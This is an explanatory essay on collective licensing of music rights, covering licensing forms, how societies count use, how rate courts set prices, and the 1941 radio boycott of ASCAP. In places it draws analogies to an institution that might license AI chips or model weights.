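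Some European countries give authors and performers moral rights, which protect their personal connection with a work and are separate from the right to be paid for it. The German band Höhner relied on these rights when the far-right NPD played its songs at campaign events in Thuringia in 2014. The courts sided with the band, and the NPD's last appeal failed in 2017. Paying the licence fee did not entitle the party to use the songs this way, because GEMA could not license the band's moral rights.

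Licences limited to certain uses are harder to classify. ASCAP's licence covers only non-dramatic public performance. A theatre staging a musical or a film-maker using a song on a soundtrack needs separate permission, which the owner can refuse. The Supreme Court explained in *BMI v. CBS* that people can negotiate dramatic rights individually, well before the performance. Owners have therefore kept a property rule for uses planned far enough ahead to negotiate, and have given it up mainly where there are too many users to deal with one at a time.

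Owners have had less success in limiting the licence to certain users. Some large publishers wanted ASCAP and BMI to go on licensing their songs to bars and radio stations but not to streaming services, which would have had to negotiate with the publishers directly. The courts that oversee the decrees ruled against this "partial withdrawal" in 2013, so a publisher had to keep its songs in the repertoire for everyone or take them out altogether. The publishers had wanted to withhold their songs from the services only because they expected to get higher rates by direct negotiation.

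### Who can still say no?

The four main forms of collective licensing are easiest to tell apart by who can still refuse a user.

Under voluntary collective licensing, owners choose whether to join a society and authorise it to act for them. An owner who stays out can refuse anyone a licence. Songwriters in ASCAP or BMI can leave every two years. The society can also refuse users a licence, unless a decree or statute imposes a duty to license, as it does on ASCAP and on every German society.

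An extended collective licence also covers owners who have never joined the society. A Swedish school with such a licence could, for example, copy pages by an author who had never heard of the society. The model emerged in Sweden in the early 1960s, after a proposal for a compulsory licence had failed. *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (Hillerström, Ghenbari Lundberg and Grettve von Rosen, 2024) explains that a society representative in its field must first freely negotiate an agreement with a user. The law then extends the agreement to non-members, including foreign ones, who have an individual right to payment and can opt out.

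Under extended collective licensing, the society can still decline to make an agreement, and a non-member can withdraw her works. Few owners in the Nordic countries have opted out, which may mean that they are content or that they don't know about the agreement. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) considers whether the model could work for AI.

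Under mandatory collective licensing, the owner keeps her right, but only a society can exercise it. She cannot opt out or make her own deals. Schovsbo's example is the 1993 European directive on satellite and cable broadcasting. Under such a rule, a film-maker cannot stop a cable company from retransmitting her film, but the society that manages her rights can, unless it has a duty to license.

Under a statutory licence the law gives permission, so neither the owner nor a society can withhold it. Once a song has come out on an authorised recording in the United States, anyone may record their own version if they give the required notice and pay. The songwriter can still refuse to allow the first recording, but not later ones once it has been released. The price in 2027 will be 13.6 cents a copy or 2.62 cents for each minute or part of a minute, whichever is more, according to Newsroom America's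 *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). A band that pressed 1,000 CDs with a four-minute version would owe $136. A society may collect the money under a statutory licence, as SoundExchange does for internet radio, but Priest points out that it has no authority to grant or withhold permission.

For many uses, the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, limits which of these forms governments can choose. Schovsbo explains that it requires countries to give authors exclusive rights over those uses. A scheme that prevents authors from exercising these rights individually breaches the convention unless the convention specifically allows it, as it does for broadcasting. The US Copyright Office favours statutory licences only in exceptional cases where the market cannot work.

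| Form | Can an individual owner refuse? | Can the society refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Yes, by staying out or leaving | Yes, unless it has a duty to license |
| Extended | Yes, by opting out | Yes, by not making an agreement |
| Mandatory | No | Yes, unless it has a duty to license |
| Statutory | No, once the law's conditions are met | No |

Copyright lawyers worry mainly about owners losing the power to refuse a licence. For a safety institution, it matters just as much whether a user it rejects can get a licence from someone else. If ASCAP could reject a user on grounds of character, the user could still approach its members one by one, because their grants to ASCAP are non-exclusive. Under mandatory licensing, the user could get a licence only from the society. Schovsbo was not writing about AI, but by analogy, a body that had to keep chips or model weights from dangerous users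 would need something like the mandatory form, without the duty to license that usually comes with a monopoly.

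## Counting use

An institution that refuses someone a licence also has to find out whether they go ahead without one. Collecting societies have monitored users for more than a century, but mostly to collect fees and share them out. Collecting a fee and sharing it out require different evidence. A society has to prove only that a bar played one song from its repertoire to show that the bar needs a licence, but it would have to know every song the bar played, and how often, to divide the fee accurately.

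A blanket licence makes it easy to prove that a bar is infringing, since any song in the repertoire will do as evidence if the bar has no licence. But use is hard to count, because a bar that has paid its flat fee has no reason to keep a list of what it plays. BMI told the US Copyright Office, in an inquiry that reported in 2025, that small businesses like the licence partly because it spares them the record-keeping.

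The type of fee also affects who has a reason to cheat. A user who pays by the play can save money by reporting fewer plays. A bar with a blanket licence pays the same fee however many plays it reports, but the songwriters share a fixed pool, so each would get more if her songs appeared more popular.

### An evening in the bar

The crudest method is to send an inspector to listen and write down the titles he recognises. The society then compares them with its repertoire and its list of licensees. American law ordinarily sets minimum damages of $750 for each work infringed, so a list of ten songs could support a claim for $7,500.

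If a visit costs the society $200 and persuades the owner to buy a $770 licence, the money was well spent. To list everything the bar played, however, the society would need an inspector there every night, at a cost of $73,000 a year. A single visit can establish that a bar plays music, but it gives very little evidence of what the bar plays during the rest of the year. An owner who recognises the inspector can also turn the music off, and an inspector can invent a few titles to appear productive.

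### One play in a hundred

ASCAP once employed people to listen to the radio and write down the songs they heard. They could not listen to every station all day, so ASCAP used those songs as a sample of everything played.

Suppose a society samples 1 per cent of all plays, choosing each independently, and counts every sampled play as 100. The probability that it misses every play of a song played 50 times is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. The song has a 31 per cent chance of being sampled once and credited with 100 plays, and a 9 per cent chance of being credited with 200 or more. If each play is worth ten cents, the songwriter has earned $5, but she will probably get nothing and may get $10 or more.

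A hit played 50,000 times will appear about 500 times in the sample, with a typical error of about 22. Its writer has earned $5,000 and will usually be paid within a few hundred dollars of that amount.

On average both songwriters get the right amount, so a random sample doesn't transfer money from obscure songs to hits, but it makes the obscure songwriter's income much less predictable. A publisher with 1,000 songs, each played 50 times, has an income as predictable as the hit songwriter's, because the sampling errors largely cancel out across its songs. For a songwriter with only one such song, they cancel out only over time. After ten similar years, the chance that the society has never sampled her song is below 1 per cent.

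Underpayment does not even out over time if the sample leaves out the places where people play a songwriter's music. ASCAP told the Copyright Office that its surveys represent licensees of all types and sizes, but also that including live performances at smaller bars and clubs would be economically impractical. BMI divides the fees from bars, shops and similar businesses using data from its other licensees, known as proxy data. If bars paid $1 million, and blues made up 20 per cent of what they played but only 2 per cent of the proxy data, blues songwriters would receive $20,000 instead of $200,000, however large the sample of proxy data was.

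The National Independent Venue Association, which represents small venues, complained to the Copyright Office that proxies favour the most successful songwriters. It cited its own unpublished study, in which performers had written 94 per cent of the songs they played in small venues. Many of these performers belonged to no society, so they would not have been paid even if every performance had been counted. None of the societies that responded thought its methods disadvantaged lesser-known writers. The Copyright Office summarised these views without deciding between them. The association seems right that proxies favour successful songwriters, though BMI says that venue licences bring in only a small part of its revenue.

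Photocopying surveys work similarly. Staff at a sample of offices or schools record the source of everything they copy for a few weeks, and the society applies the results to the rest of the year and to similar organisations. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court described how the Copyright Clearance Center set a company's annual fee partly from a limited survey of this kind. Employees do most of the work by filling in forms. They may forget to do it or copy less during the survey, and a company whose fee depends on the result has a reason to let this happen.

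### Reports from users and songwriters

A user's own report can cover everything it played. Television and film producers list the music in each programme on cue sheets, which their contracts commonly require them to send to the societies. This takes fairly little work because producers have usually had to get permission for the music anyway. ASCAP finds cue sheets less complete for live sport, where usually nobody in the stadium writes down the songs.

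Usage reports are weak evidence because the person who owes the money often supplies them. Global Music Rights complained to the Copyright Office that some users send data that are incomplete, inaccurate or deliberately manipulated to understate their use. A society has an interest in saying this, but users do have an incentive to underreport wherever the fee depends on use. Reports also don't help find unlicensed users, since a bar without a licence is unlikely to report the songs it played.

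Venues and promoters generally don't have to submit concert setlists. According to the National Independent Talent Organization, ASCAP directly tracks only the 2,500 biggest shows and BMI the 300 biggest tours. Reporting for smaller concerts depends largely on the performers. ASCAP and BMI have websites where songwriters can report their own concerts, and SESAC receives more than 17,000 setlists a year through its equivalent. The talent organisation said performers had repeatedly told it the process was too cumbersome for the money.

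A songwriter who reports her own performances has an incentive to exaggerate, because she can claim to have played a song that she left out of the set. A society can compare her report with setlists on fan websites, but there may not be any for a weeknight show in a small club. Honest reports can also fail to reach the right society. Richard Paul, a songwriter, told the Copyright Office that when he reported performing songs he had written with BMI members, ASCAP did not pass the setlists on to BMI.

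### Logs and fingerprints

Streaming services log plays automatically, so recording each additional play costs almost nothing, but somebody still has to process the logs. The Digital Media Association, which represents the services, said that they report billions of performances a year, that some societies may be unable to handle so much data, and that some do not want the reports at all.

These logs remove the sampling error, but the company that owes the royalties keeps them. It could delete plays or assign them to a cheaper type of subscription. The society therefore needs a right to inspect the original records.

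Audio fingerprinting gives a collecting society evidence from outside the company it licenses. Software reduces a few seconds of sound to a compact numerical pattern and looks for the same pattern in a database of known recordings. Monitoring companies use this to track thousands of radio stations, and ASCAP buys this kind of data. A station cannot hide a song by leaving it out of a report, because the monitoring company picks up the broadcast itself. The station might avoid detection by changing the song's speed or pitch enough to prevent a match, but its listeners would probably notice.

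Fingerprinting works best on recordings. A bar band's version of a song differs from the record in tempo, key and instruments, so a system looking for an exact recording may miss it. Even at $2 a day, fingerprinting would use up $730 of a bar's $770 annual licence fee. CribNote Entertainment, a company that commented in the inquiry, thought audio recognition would probably cost such businesses more than the licence itself. The National Music Publishers' Association argued that because songwriters and publishers bear the societies' costs, they should decide whether a complete count is worth paying for.

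### Royalties without an owner

A collecting society can have a perfect log of plays and still not know whom to pay. Streaming services identify each recording by a standard code, but the code often comes without the names of the songwriters or publishers. One song can exist in hundreds of recordings, and its co-writers may have different publishers.

The United States has tried to solve this problem on a large scale. Streaming services owe songwriters a "mechanical" royalty for reproducing their songs, separate from the royalty for performing them. Since January 2021 the non-profit Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has run a statutory blanket licence for this right under the Music Modernization Act of 2018. The Act also limited the services' liability for past unlicensed use if they gave the MLC the royalties they had been unable to match to an owner. The MLC received about $424 million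 of these royalties in February 2021 (Cantrell, 2021, *The MLC Receives $424 Million In Historical Unmatched Royalties From DSPs*).

The total later fell to about $397 million. Interspace Music, a company blog, attributes the drop to adjustments in royalty rates. According to The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026), the MLC had by then paid out nearly $236 million, or just over 59 per cent of the total. It had distributed more than 97 per cent of the money from 2008–2012, but about 56 per cent from 2013–2017 and nearly 60 per cent from 2018–2020.

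About $161 million of the old royalties was left. The MLC paid out another $1.9 million that May, and at that monthly rate the rest would take about seven years. In July it paid out $615,000, and at that rate the rest would take almost 22 years. Progress may well slow further, since the easiest matches presumably came first.

The MLC does better with new royalties. The MLC's *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reports that it matched nearly 83 per cent of about $86.8 million in royalties, mainly for April's streams, at the first attempt. It keeps trying to match the rest as owners register their songs, and has now matched over 92 per cent of all royalties since 2021. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* puts unmatched royalties under the new licence at about $328.2 million, or 7.8 per cent of the total processed. This excludes royalties for songs that the MLC has identified but whose owners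 have not claimed their full shares.

After at least three years, the law requires the MLC to distribute what remains of this money according to market share. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* explains that payments will begin in April 2027 with streams from January 2021, and that each song will be paid in proportion to what it has already earned. If the matched songs on one service earned $95,000 that month and $5,000 is left over, a song that earned $950 will get another $50, plus interest, and a song that the MLC never matched will get nothing.

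Songwriters with complete records therefore gain from the missing records of others. Large publishers are likely to do well because they can employ people to keep registrations up to date. The Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years before distributing the older royalties this way, according to Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur*. Waiting gives missing owners more time to come forward but delays payment to everyone else.

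### Songs that only bots played

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited a different weakness in the logs. He obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, put them on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and used automated accounts to play them. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that he took in $8,091,843.64 and used up to 10,000 accounts.

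According to The Washington Times (2026), federal prosecutors said he needed so many songs because the services would have noticed a sudden surge in plays of one unknown track. AI Musicpreneur (2026), a trade website, describes 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day, earning an estimated $1.2 million a year. That is about 661,000 plays a day, at roughly half a cent each. Spread over 200,000 songs, those plays come to only three or four per song per day, which could easily go unnoticed.

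The accounts should have looked much stranger than the songs. An account that plays 636 songs a day has only about two minutes and sixteen seconds for each, even if it never stops, and no human listener keeps that up every day. A check on plays per account would have been harder to evade than a check on plays per song, though Smith could have opened more accounts.

A music distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, according to Novaknown, but the payments continued for years. His bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). AI Musicpreneur credits the MLC with halting its payments and raising the alarm early in 2023. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according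 to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

The logs in this case were accurate in that the accounts had played the songs, but they did not record whether anyone was listening. The money came out of the pool that pays other musicians, so the services had less reason to look closely than if each false play had cost them half a cent.

### What a meter needs

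The history of music licensing suggests four requirements for a reliable meter, whatever it counts:

1. **An identifiable unit.** Everyone must be able to agree on what counts as one use, and the unit must be close to what the institution cares about. A stream is easy to identify, but Smith showed that it can be a poor measure of listening. Tracing how far one work influenced an AI model is harder still, while a chip is at least a physical object that somebody can count.
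2. **A record the payer cannot easily alter.** Fingerprinting meets this requirement better than a cue sheet does. Where the recipients share a pool, they must not be able to inflate the record either.
3. **A right to audit.** The Music Modernization Act lets the MLC audit a streaming service, but no more than once in three years. There must also be a penalty for breaking the rules. The MLC can terminate a service's blanket licence if it does not comply with the legal terms, which is a rare case of a collecting body with power to cut off a user under a statutory licence.
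4. **Ownership data.** Without it, the society can collect money but cannot pay the right people.

The fourth requirement may favour a single institution the most. Hviid, Schroff and Street argue in *Regulating Collective Management Organisations by Competition* (2016) that once music is digital, the case for a natural monopoly is stronger for the ownership database than for monitoring. The MLC (2025) reports that its database had more than 50 million works by late 2025. But size alone proves little. BMI told the Copyright Office that its small rival Pro Music Rights claimed two million works, including music purportedly generated by its own AI program, and had greatly overstated its market share.

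An institution that only had to refuse dangerous users would not need most of this ownership data, because it would have no royalties to divide. It would need to know who its users were, and it could tolerate far fewer mistakes in detecting what they did. When the MLC found in 2026 that an error had caused it to overpay some members and underpay others, it could correct their later payments, but there may be no way to correct a harmful use of an AI model afterwards. A sample that is good enough for dividing royalties could also be nearly useless for detecting harmful use. If an inspector checked 1 per cent of uses at random, someone who broke the rules five times would have about a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice.

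## Setting the price

A collecting society can use a count of plays to divide its income, but the count does not determine how much a bar should pay. Because ASCAP has a duty to license, it cannot have final authority over the price.

### Why there is no market price to copy

The owner of a single song usually faces competition. Besen (2008), in *Regulating Intellectual (Property) Monopolies*, gives the example of a film producer choosing music for a soundtrack. If one song is worth $10,000 to the film and the producer could have another, worth $9,000, for free, the first song's owner can charge at most $1,000. A blanket licence covers both songs for one fee, so competition between their owners doesn't hold that fee down.

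Economic theory is not much help in finding a competitive price. Judge Steven Menashi explained why in the Second Circuit's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026), a federal appeal over the royalties that concert promoters pay BMI. Competition pushes a price towards the cost of supplying one more customer, and licensing one more user costs BMI nothing. It may even save money, because BMI has one fewer possible infringer to look for. The competitive price would therefore be zero or less, and songwriters would earn nothing.

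Some buyers are also powerful. In a bilateral monopoly, where one dominant seller faces one dominant buyer, economic theory gives a range of prices rather than a single price. If a licence is worth $10 million to the promoters and BMI would accept $2 million rather than get nothing, both sides would gain from any price in between.

### Who decides, and by what standard

A federal court, known as the rate court, settles ASCAP's and BMI's fee disputes. ASCAP's decree has provided for one since 1950 and BMI's since 1994. Judges consider a fee reasonable if it matches the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when the two bargain independently. Since nobody can observe that price, the court usually starts from benchmarks, which are earlier agreements between the same or similar parties, and adjusts them for differences in the rights or the economic circumstances. The society has to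 prove that its proposed fee is reasonable.

The Copyright Royalty Board sets prices for statutory licences, normally every five years and for a whole industry. For internet radio, it too must set the rates that willing buyers and sellers would have agreed to. For songwriters' mechanical royalties, it used to weigh four aims, including a fair return for the owner, a fair income for the user and little disruption to the industries. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced these aims with the willing-buyer standard. Noti-Victor and Tang regret the change because nobody can deduce a free-market rate from a market that the law already regulates.

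The parties can still settle. In 2026 the Copyright Royalty Board adopted internet radio rates that the Educational Media Foundation, a religious broadcaster, had agreed to in a settlement with SoundExchange. But an industry-wide settlement is harder to reach than a deal between two parties. Noti-Victor and Tang point out that the Board rejected one settlement of mechanical royalties after a single participant objected.

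Most other countries use a specialised body. In Britain a society draws up its own licensing scheme, and users who object can refer it to the Copyright Tribunal, which may substitute whatever terms it finds reasonable in the circumstances. The Tribunal must also consider what similar users pay, so that a society does not discriminate unreasonably. In Canada a society files a proposed tariff with the Copyright Board, users can object, and the Board approves the tariff with any changes it thinks necessary. Since 2019 the rates have had to be "fair and equitable". The Board must consider the public interest and what a willing buyer and seller would agree in a competitive market.

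German societies also set their own tariffs. Under the Collecting Societies Act, these should normally reflect the financial benefit that the user gets from the works, with reasonable regard to users' religious, cultural and social interests. Disputes go first to an arbitration board at the patent office, and a party that rejects the board's proposal can go to court. Because the German standard starts from the user's benefit, there is less need to imagine what a market would charge, but somebody still has to decide what share of that benefit the owners deserve.

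### A share of revenue or a fee per play

A price also needs a unit. PolicyRisk's *Commercial Broadcasters Get Updated Nonsubscription Music Royalty Terms* gives a rate of $0.0030 per performance in 2028 for American broadcasters that stream recordings online, where a performance is one recording reaching one listener. A station with 10 million performances would owe $30,000. If the station earned $200,000 that year, a fee of 15 per cent of revenue (a figure chosen only to make the two bills equal) would cost the same. The bills diverge as soon as something changes:

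| What happens | Revenue | Performances | 15% of revenue | $0.003 per performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year goes as expected | $200,000 | 10 million | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Advertising income halves | $100,000 | 10 million | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| The audience doubles but income does not | $200,000 | 20 million | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Talk replaces a quarter of the songs | $200,000 | 7.5 million | $30,000 | $22,500 |

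If a station pays a share of its revenue, owners receive less in a bad year and more in a good one, even if the music had nothing to do with the change. The station pays nothing extra for playing another song. If it pays a fee per play instead, the station carries the risk, and it can save money by playing less music. A popular station that sells few advertisements could be ruined. According to Holland, early analysis of the Board's 2007 rates for internet radio suggested that even Pandora, one of the largest services, could not stay profitable. Minimum fees protect owners when hardly anyone listens. A commercial broadcaster must pay at least $1,200 a channel in 2028, up to a limit of 100 channels.

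Charging a share of revenue also leads to disputes over which revenue to count. MobiTV supplied television and music to mobile phone companies. ASCAP wanted a percentage of what the phone companies' customers paid, and calculated a fee of $41 million for 2003–2011. MobiTV wanted to use the much smaller wholesale payments, and calculated $301,258 for 2003–2009. The court accepted MobiTV's approach, according to Noti-Victor and Tang. Stanford Fair Use's *Music Choice v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2026) summarises a more recent dispute, in which SoundExchange and a supplier of background music disagreed over whether "gross proceeds" included income that came partly from another of the supplier's services.

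### Sixteen decisions

Noti-Victor and Tang found only sixteen occasions when a rate court had set a rate, twelve for ASCAP and four for BMI. The court matched or came close to the user's proposal in just under 40 per cent of them, and chose a figure roughly between the two proposals in just under 30 per cent. It adopted the society's rate in only two. Redactions hid the outcome in two more. In another, the judge sided first with the user and then with the society, before an appeals court vacated the decision a second time.

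They argue that the threat of going to court keeps prices down even when nobody carries it out. Neither side can predict the judge's figure, so both have a reason to settle. A society must offer similar users whatever rate the court sets for one of them, high or low, so it is risky for ASCAP to test an aggressive demand in court. Under the Copyright Royalty Board's timetable, by contrast, everybody tends to return for an expensive hearing every five years.

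American radio provides some support for this argument. Stations wanted one court to hear their disputes with ASCAP and BMI together. According to Complete Music Update's *BMI and ASCAP lock in higher royalty rates with US radio broadcasters* (2025), this would probably have led the two societies to argue over their market shares. Both settled in August 2025, but the stations did not get a cheaper licence. BMI's rate had been 1.78 per cent of revenue, less a standard deduction, and rose to 2.14 per cent for 2022 and 2.20 per cent from 2026, according to Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement*. The threat of a hearing evidently puts pressure on users as well.

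The small number of decisions is also weak evidence that the negotiated prices are right. A bar that owes $770 a year cannot afford a five-week trial, so it may accept a bad price. The win rates are hard to interpret too, because each side chooses what to ask for. If societies usually open with very high demands, a judge who picks a reasonable figure will seem to favour users.

Two of the sixteen decisions set only interim fees, and two others concerned whether the user owed ASCAP anything at all. The list omits a 2015 decision in BMI's favor on what Pandora owed it.

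### Pandora and the publishers who left

Pandora paid ASCAP 1.85 per cent of its revenue under a licence that ended in 2010. Large music publishers thought this far too little, especially since record companies were getting about half of Pandora's revenue for the recordings. In 2011 ASCAP changed its rules to let publishers withdraw some of their rights, and EMI withdrew its digital rights that year. Sony/ATV and Universal Music Publishing Group followed in 2013.

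Pandora then had to negotiate with each of them directly. EMI agreed to terms based on the old 1.85 per cent. Sony's deal implied a rate of about 2.3 per cent for the whole ASCAP repertoire, and Universal's about 3.4 per cent. ASCAP presented the newer deals to the rate court as evidence of free-market rates. It asked for 1.85 per cent for 2011 and 2012, 2.5 per cent for 2013 and 3 per cent for 2014 and 2015. Pandora wanted 1.7 per cent for all five years.

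Judge Denise Cote ruled against partial withdrawal in September 2013. At a trial in early 2014, she still had to decide whether the direct deals could serve as benchmarks, which depended on how freely Pandora had entered into them. Pandora had asked Sony for a list of its songs so that it could take them down if the talks failed, but Sony had not supplied one. Pandora therefore had to sign, shut down, or keep playing the songs and risk enormous damages for infringement. Cote also found that Sony, Universal and ASCAP had coordinated with one another, which weakened the case for the direct deals because it depended on the publishers having acted as independent competitors.

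She refused to rely on the Sony and Universal deals and set the rate at 1.85 per cent for all five years. The Second Circuit upheld her decision in 2015. She considered the coordination when deciding how much weight to give the deals as evidence, and did not hold anyone liable under antitrust law. Noti-Victor and Tang praise her for not treating Pandora's success as a reason to raise the rate, since much of that success came from its own technology.

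In May 2015 Judge Louis Stanton, who oversaw BMI's decree at the same courthouse, applied the same standard but disagreed about which deals had been freely negotiated. He accepted recent direct deals as good evidence of the market and set Pandora's BMI rate at 2.5 per cent. Pandora would have had to pay BMI about a third more than ASCAP, although their repertoires are similar in size.

### The price of a concert

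The latest significant rate decision is the Second Circuit's February 2026 ruling on concerts. Since 1998, BMI had licensed the promoters' association, most of whose members belong to Live Nation or AEG. The fees came to about 0.21 per cent of the face value of tickets. For 2018–2022, BMI asked for 0.8 per cent of a wider revenue base. After a five-week trial, Judge Stanton set a rate of 0.5 per cent in 2023 and added ticketing fees, box suites and VIP packages to the base.

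The Second Circuit vacated both parts of the decision. Every domestic benchmark had used the face value of tickets, and the court saw no good reason to change this. A fee of 0.25 per cent on $100 million raises the same $250,000 as 0.2 per cent on $125 million, so a wider base only adds work unless the aim is to raise the price. The work could be considerable. AEG's chief executive testified that about 294 of 300 box suites were sold on annual contracts covering sport as well as music, which made it hard to tell how much of the price was for any one concert.

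The appeals court thought that Stanton, in setting the rate, had given too much weight to deals with SESAC and Global Music Rights, the smaller societies outside the decrees, and should not have used deals with promoters outside the association. That left benchmarks of 0.21 per cent from BMI, 0.27 from ASCAP, 0.40 from SESAC and possibly 0.63 from Global Music Rights. The four average 0.38 per cent, or 0.33 if the BMI and ASCAP figures are counted twice. Menashi expected a well-supported rate to be much lower than 0.5 per cent, though perhaps higher than the old one, and sent the case back to the trial court. The dispute is over whether songwriters and publishers get 21 cents, 50 cents or something in between from a $100 ticket.

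BMI (2026) disagreed with much of the ruling but welcomed the court's acceptance that free-market deals can count as evidence. It petitioned the US Supreme Court in August (Blatt, 2026).

### Benchmarks made in the court's shadow

If the threat of a rate court influences negotiations, as Noti-Victor and Tang believe, the resulting agreements are poor evidence of what the parties would have agreed without that threat. BMI conceded this about ASCAP's 2018 deal with the concert promoters, describing its rate as the two sides' guess at how Judge Cote would have ruled. The deal nonetheless became evidence for a different judge's decision. Statutory rates can have the same effect on negotiations. Noti-Victor and Tang cite a stock market filing in which Spotify said that some of its direct licences with publishers generally followed the statutory rate.

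ASCAP argued in the concert case that deals with SESAC and Global Music Rights avoid this problem because no decree binds those societies. But their freedom to refuse a licence can raise the price. A court can choose between benchmarks that a regulator may have lowered and benchmarks that market power may have raised, but it has no market free of both influences to check them against.

Converting a small society's price into a large one's also magnifies any error in the estimate of the small society's share. If a society with 5 per cent of the songs played charges 0.06 per cent of revenue, the equivalent rate for a society with 45 per cent is 0.54 per cent. If the small society's share was really 9 per cent, the equivalent rate is 0.30 per cent. The promoters' economist found a similar effect in the concert case, where a difference of four percentage points in the estimate of Global Music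 Rights' share doubled the implied rate for BMI.

Even so, benchmarks limit the rates a judge can plausibly choose. The ones that survived the concert appeal ranged widely, from 0.21 to 0.63 per cent, but BMI's proposed 0.8 per cent was above all of them. The rate court may be better at rejecting extreme prices than at finding a correct one.

### Playing now and paying later

BMI's old licence with the promoters expired at the end of 2013. More than twelve years later, the two sides still had no final price for concerts held in 2014. The concerts went ahead, as the decree allows, and the two sides agreed an interim fee close to the old rate. The final fee will apply retroactively.

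A user who expects the price to rise can gain from delay if it pays no interest on what it owes. If the promoters underpaid by $1 million in 2014 and BMI could have earned 4 per cent a year on that sum, waiting until 2023 cost BMI about $423,000. Stanton refused to add interest because he regarded the final fee as full compensation. The Second Circuit held that he was entitled to refuse, though other judges have awarded interest.

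Negotiated settlements can be late too. The 2025 radio deal with BMI (2025) was retroactive to January 2022. Broadcast Law Blog's *BMI and ASCAP Enter into Agreements with Commercial Radio Industry* reports that the ASCAP and BMI deals run through 2029. A fixed timetable does not guarantee speed either. In the summer of 2022, the Copyright Royalty Board was still settling streaming services' mechanical royalties for 2018–2022. Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to* (2026) reported in October that the services have already filed their proposals for 2028–2032.

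### Paying owners and preventing harm

All these institutions set prices that pay owners while limiting what a monopoly can charge. Economists also recommend prices to make people take account of the harm they do to others. The usual example is a tax on pollution.

A use might be worth $100 to the user but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 million of damage to strangers, which is an expected harm of $1,000. A willing buyer and a willing seller might agree on $50, because neither would suffer the damage. A corrective price would be $1,000, so the user would not go ahead. If the use were harmless, the corrective price would be zero, although the seller would still want $50.

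No rate court has been asked to set a corrective price, and the usual methods would not help much. Past licences give some evidence of what the use was worth to the buyer and seller, but none of losses to third parties. A court would need other evidence, such as accident records, safety tests or insurers' estimates. German tariffs do take account of wider interests, but mainly to make licences cheaper for deserving users.

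Retroactive pricing would also work badly for AI access, though a songwriter who is paid late, with interest, loses fairly little. A corrective price is supposed to change what the user does, and a user who can start at once and learn the price nine years later can only guess at it when deciding whether to go ahead. Even a correct guess may not deter him if the damage could exceed everything he owns, because a person with $1 million has little more to fear from a bill for $10 billion than from one for $1 million. An institution worried about harm on that scale would have to collect the money in advance, require insurance or refuse him access.

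## When users can do without the licence

A collecting society's price matters only to people who need its licence. A broadcaster that dislikes ASCAP's terms can play other music, if enough of it exists. A university can argue that the law already allows its copying. Someone taping a record at home can usually do without a licence because nobody will find out.

### Ten months without ASCAP

In the 1930s American radio stations paid ASCAP 5 per cent of their advertising revenue. Their licences were due to expire at the end of 1940, and ASCAP proposed new ten-year licences that added a 7.5 per cent fee for the networks. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* says ASCAP meant to triple its charges. Broadcasting (1950), a trade magazine looking back on the dispute, put the increase at 70 to 100 per cent, which fits better with estimates from the time. Radio had paid ASCAP about $5.1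 million in 1940 and would have paid about $9 million under the new terms. ASCAP also offered some reductions to smaller stations, which the magazine considered an obvious attempt to split the industry.

The broadcasters had created BMI in 1939 to have something else to play. Its president, Neville Miller, returned from a 25,000-mile tour in January 1940 with contracts from 160 stations. BMI then had about $900,000 in assured funds. Its planners had considered $1.5 million the minimum, but they went ahead, and licensing began on 1 April. BMI acquired the performing rights in some 2,500 pieces from one publisher, mostly hillbilly, cowboy and folk music, and bought another 2,000 from a second. By June it was producing about seven new songs a week, along with 25 new arrangements of out-of-copyright tunes. It paid writers one cent each time a station broadcast a song, so 20 performances on a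 network of 50 stations earned $10.

The networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's music on 1 January 1941. BMI did not yet have enough songs to fill the gap, and Radio World describes most of those it had as third-rate. Stations played Stephen Foster's "I Dream of Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" until people were sick of it. They also played Latin American songs such as "Perfidia", and the country and black music that the trade called "hillbilly" and "race" records, which ASCAP had looked down on. The comedian Jack Benny had to give up his theme tune. The bandleader Glenn Miller recorded a swing version of "Song of the Volga Boatmen", which nobody owned.

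The Mutual network gave in first, agreeing in May to pay ASCAP 3 per cent of its gross receipts for four years and 3.5 per cent after that. Time's *Radio* column described how Mutual's general manager telephoned station owners for their votes. He got 86 of 169, one more than he needed. NAB (1941), speaking for the broadcasters, objected that ASCAP had still not offered a licence that complied with its new consent decree. NBC and CBS held out until 29 October, and ASCAP's songs returned to their programmes at midnight.

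The two networks agreed to pay 2.75 per cent of their net receipts from selling airtime, and stations would pay 2.25 per cent on their local programmes. The trade expected radio's payments to ASCAP to fall to about $3 million a year through 1949. Time's *Radio* column more cautiously put the annual reduction at $1 million or more, and reported that the dispute had cost ASCAP $4 million in 1941 alone.

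Stations saved less than the fall in ASCAP's rate suggests, because they now had to pay two societies. BMI had planned to charge them at least 1.5 per cent of their net income in 1941. If it did, and if the two societies counted income in roughly the same way, a station with both licences would have paid at least 3.75 per cent.

In 1941, nobody disputed that a station needed ASCAP's permission to play ASCAP's songs. ASCAP still had to accept about a third of what it had asked for, because people kept listening to the radio without its music. The boycott worked partly because the broadcasters acted together, which left listeners few other stations that played the hits. The government's antitrust case that February also weakened ASCAP, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to BMI.

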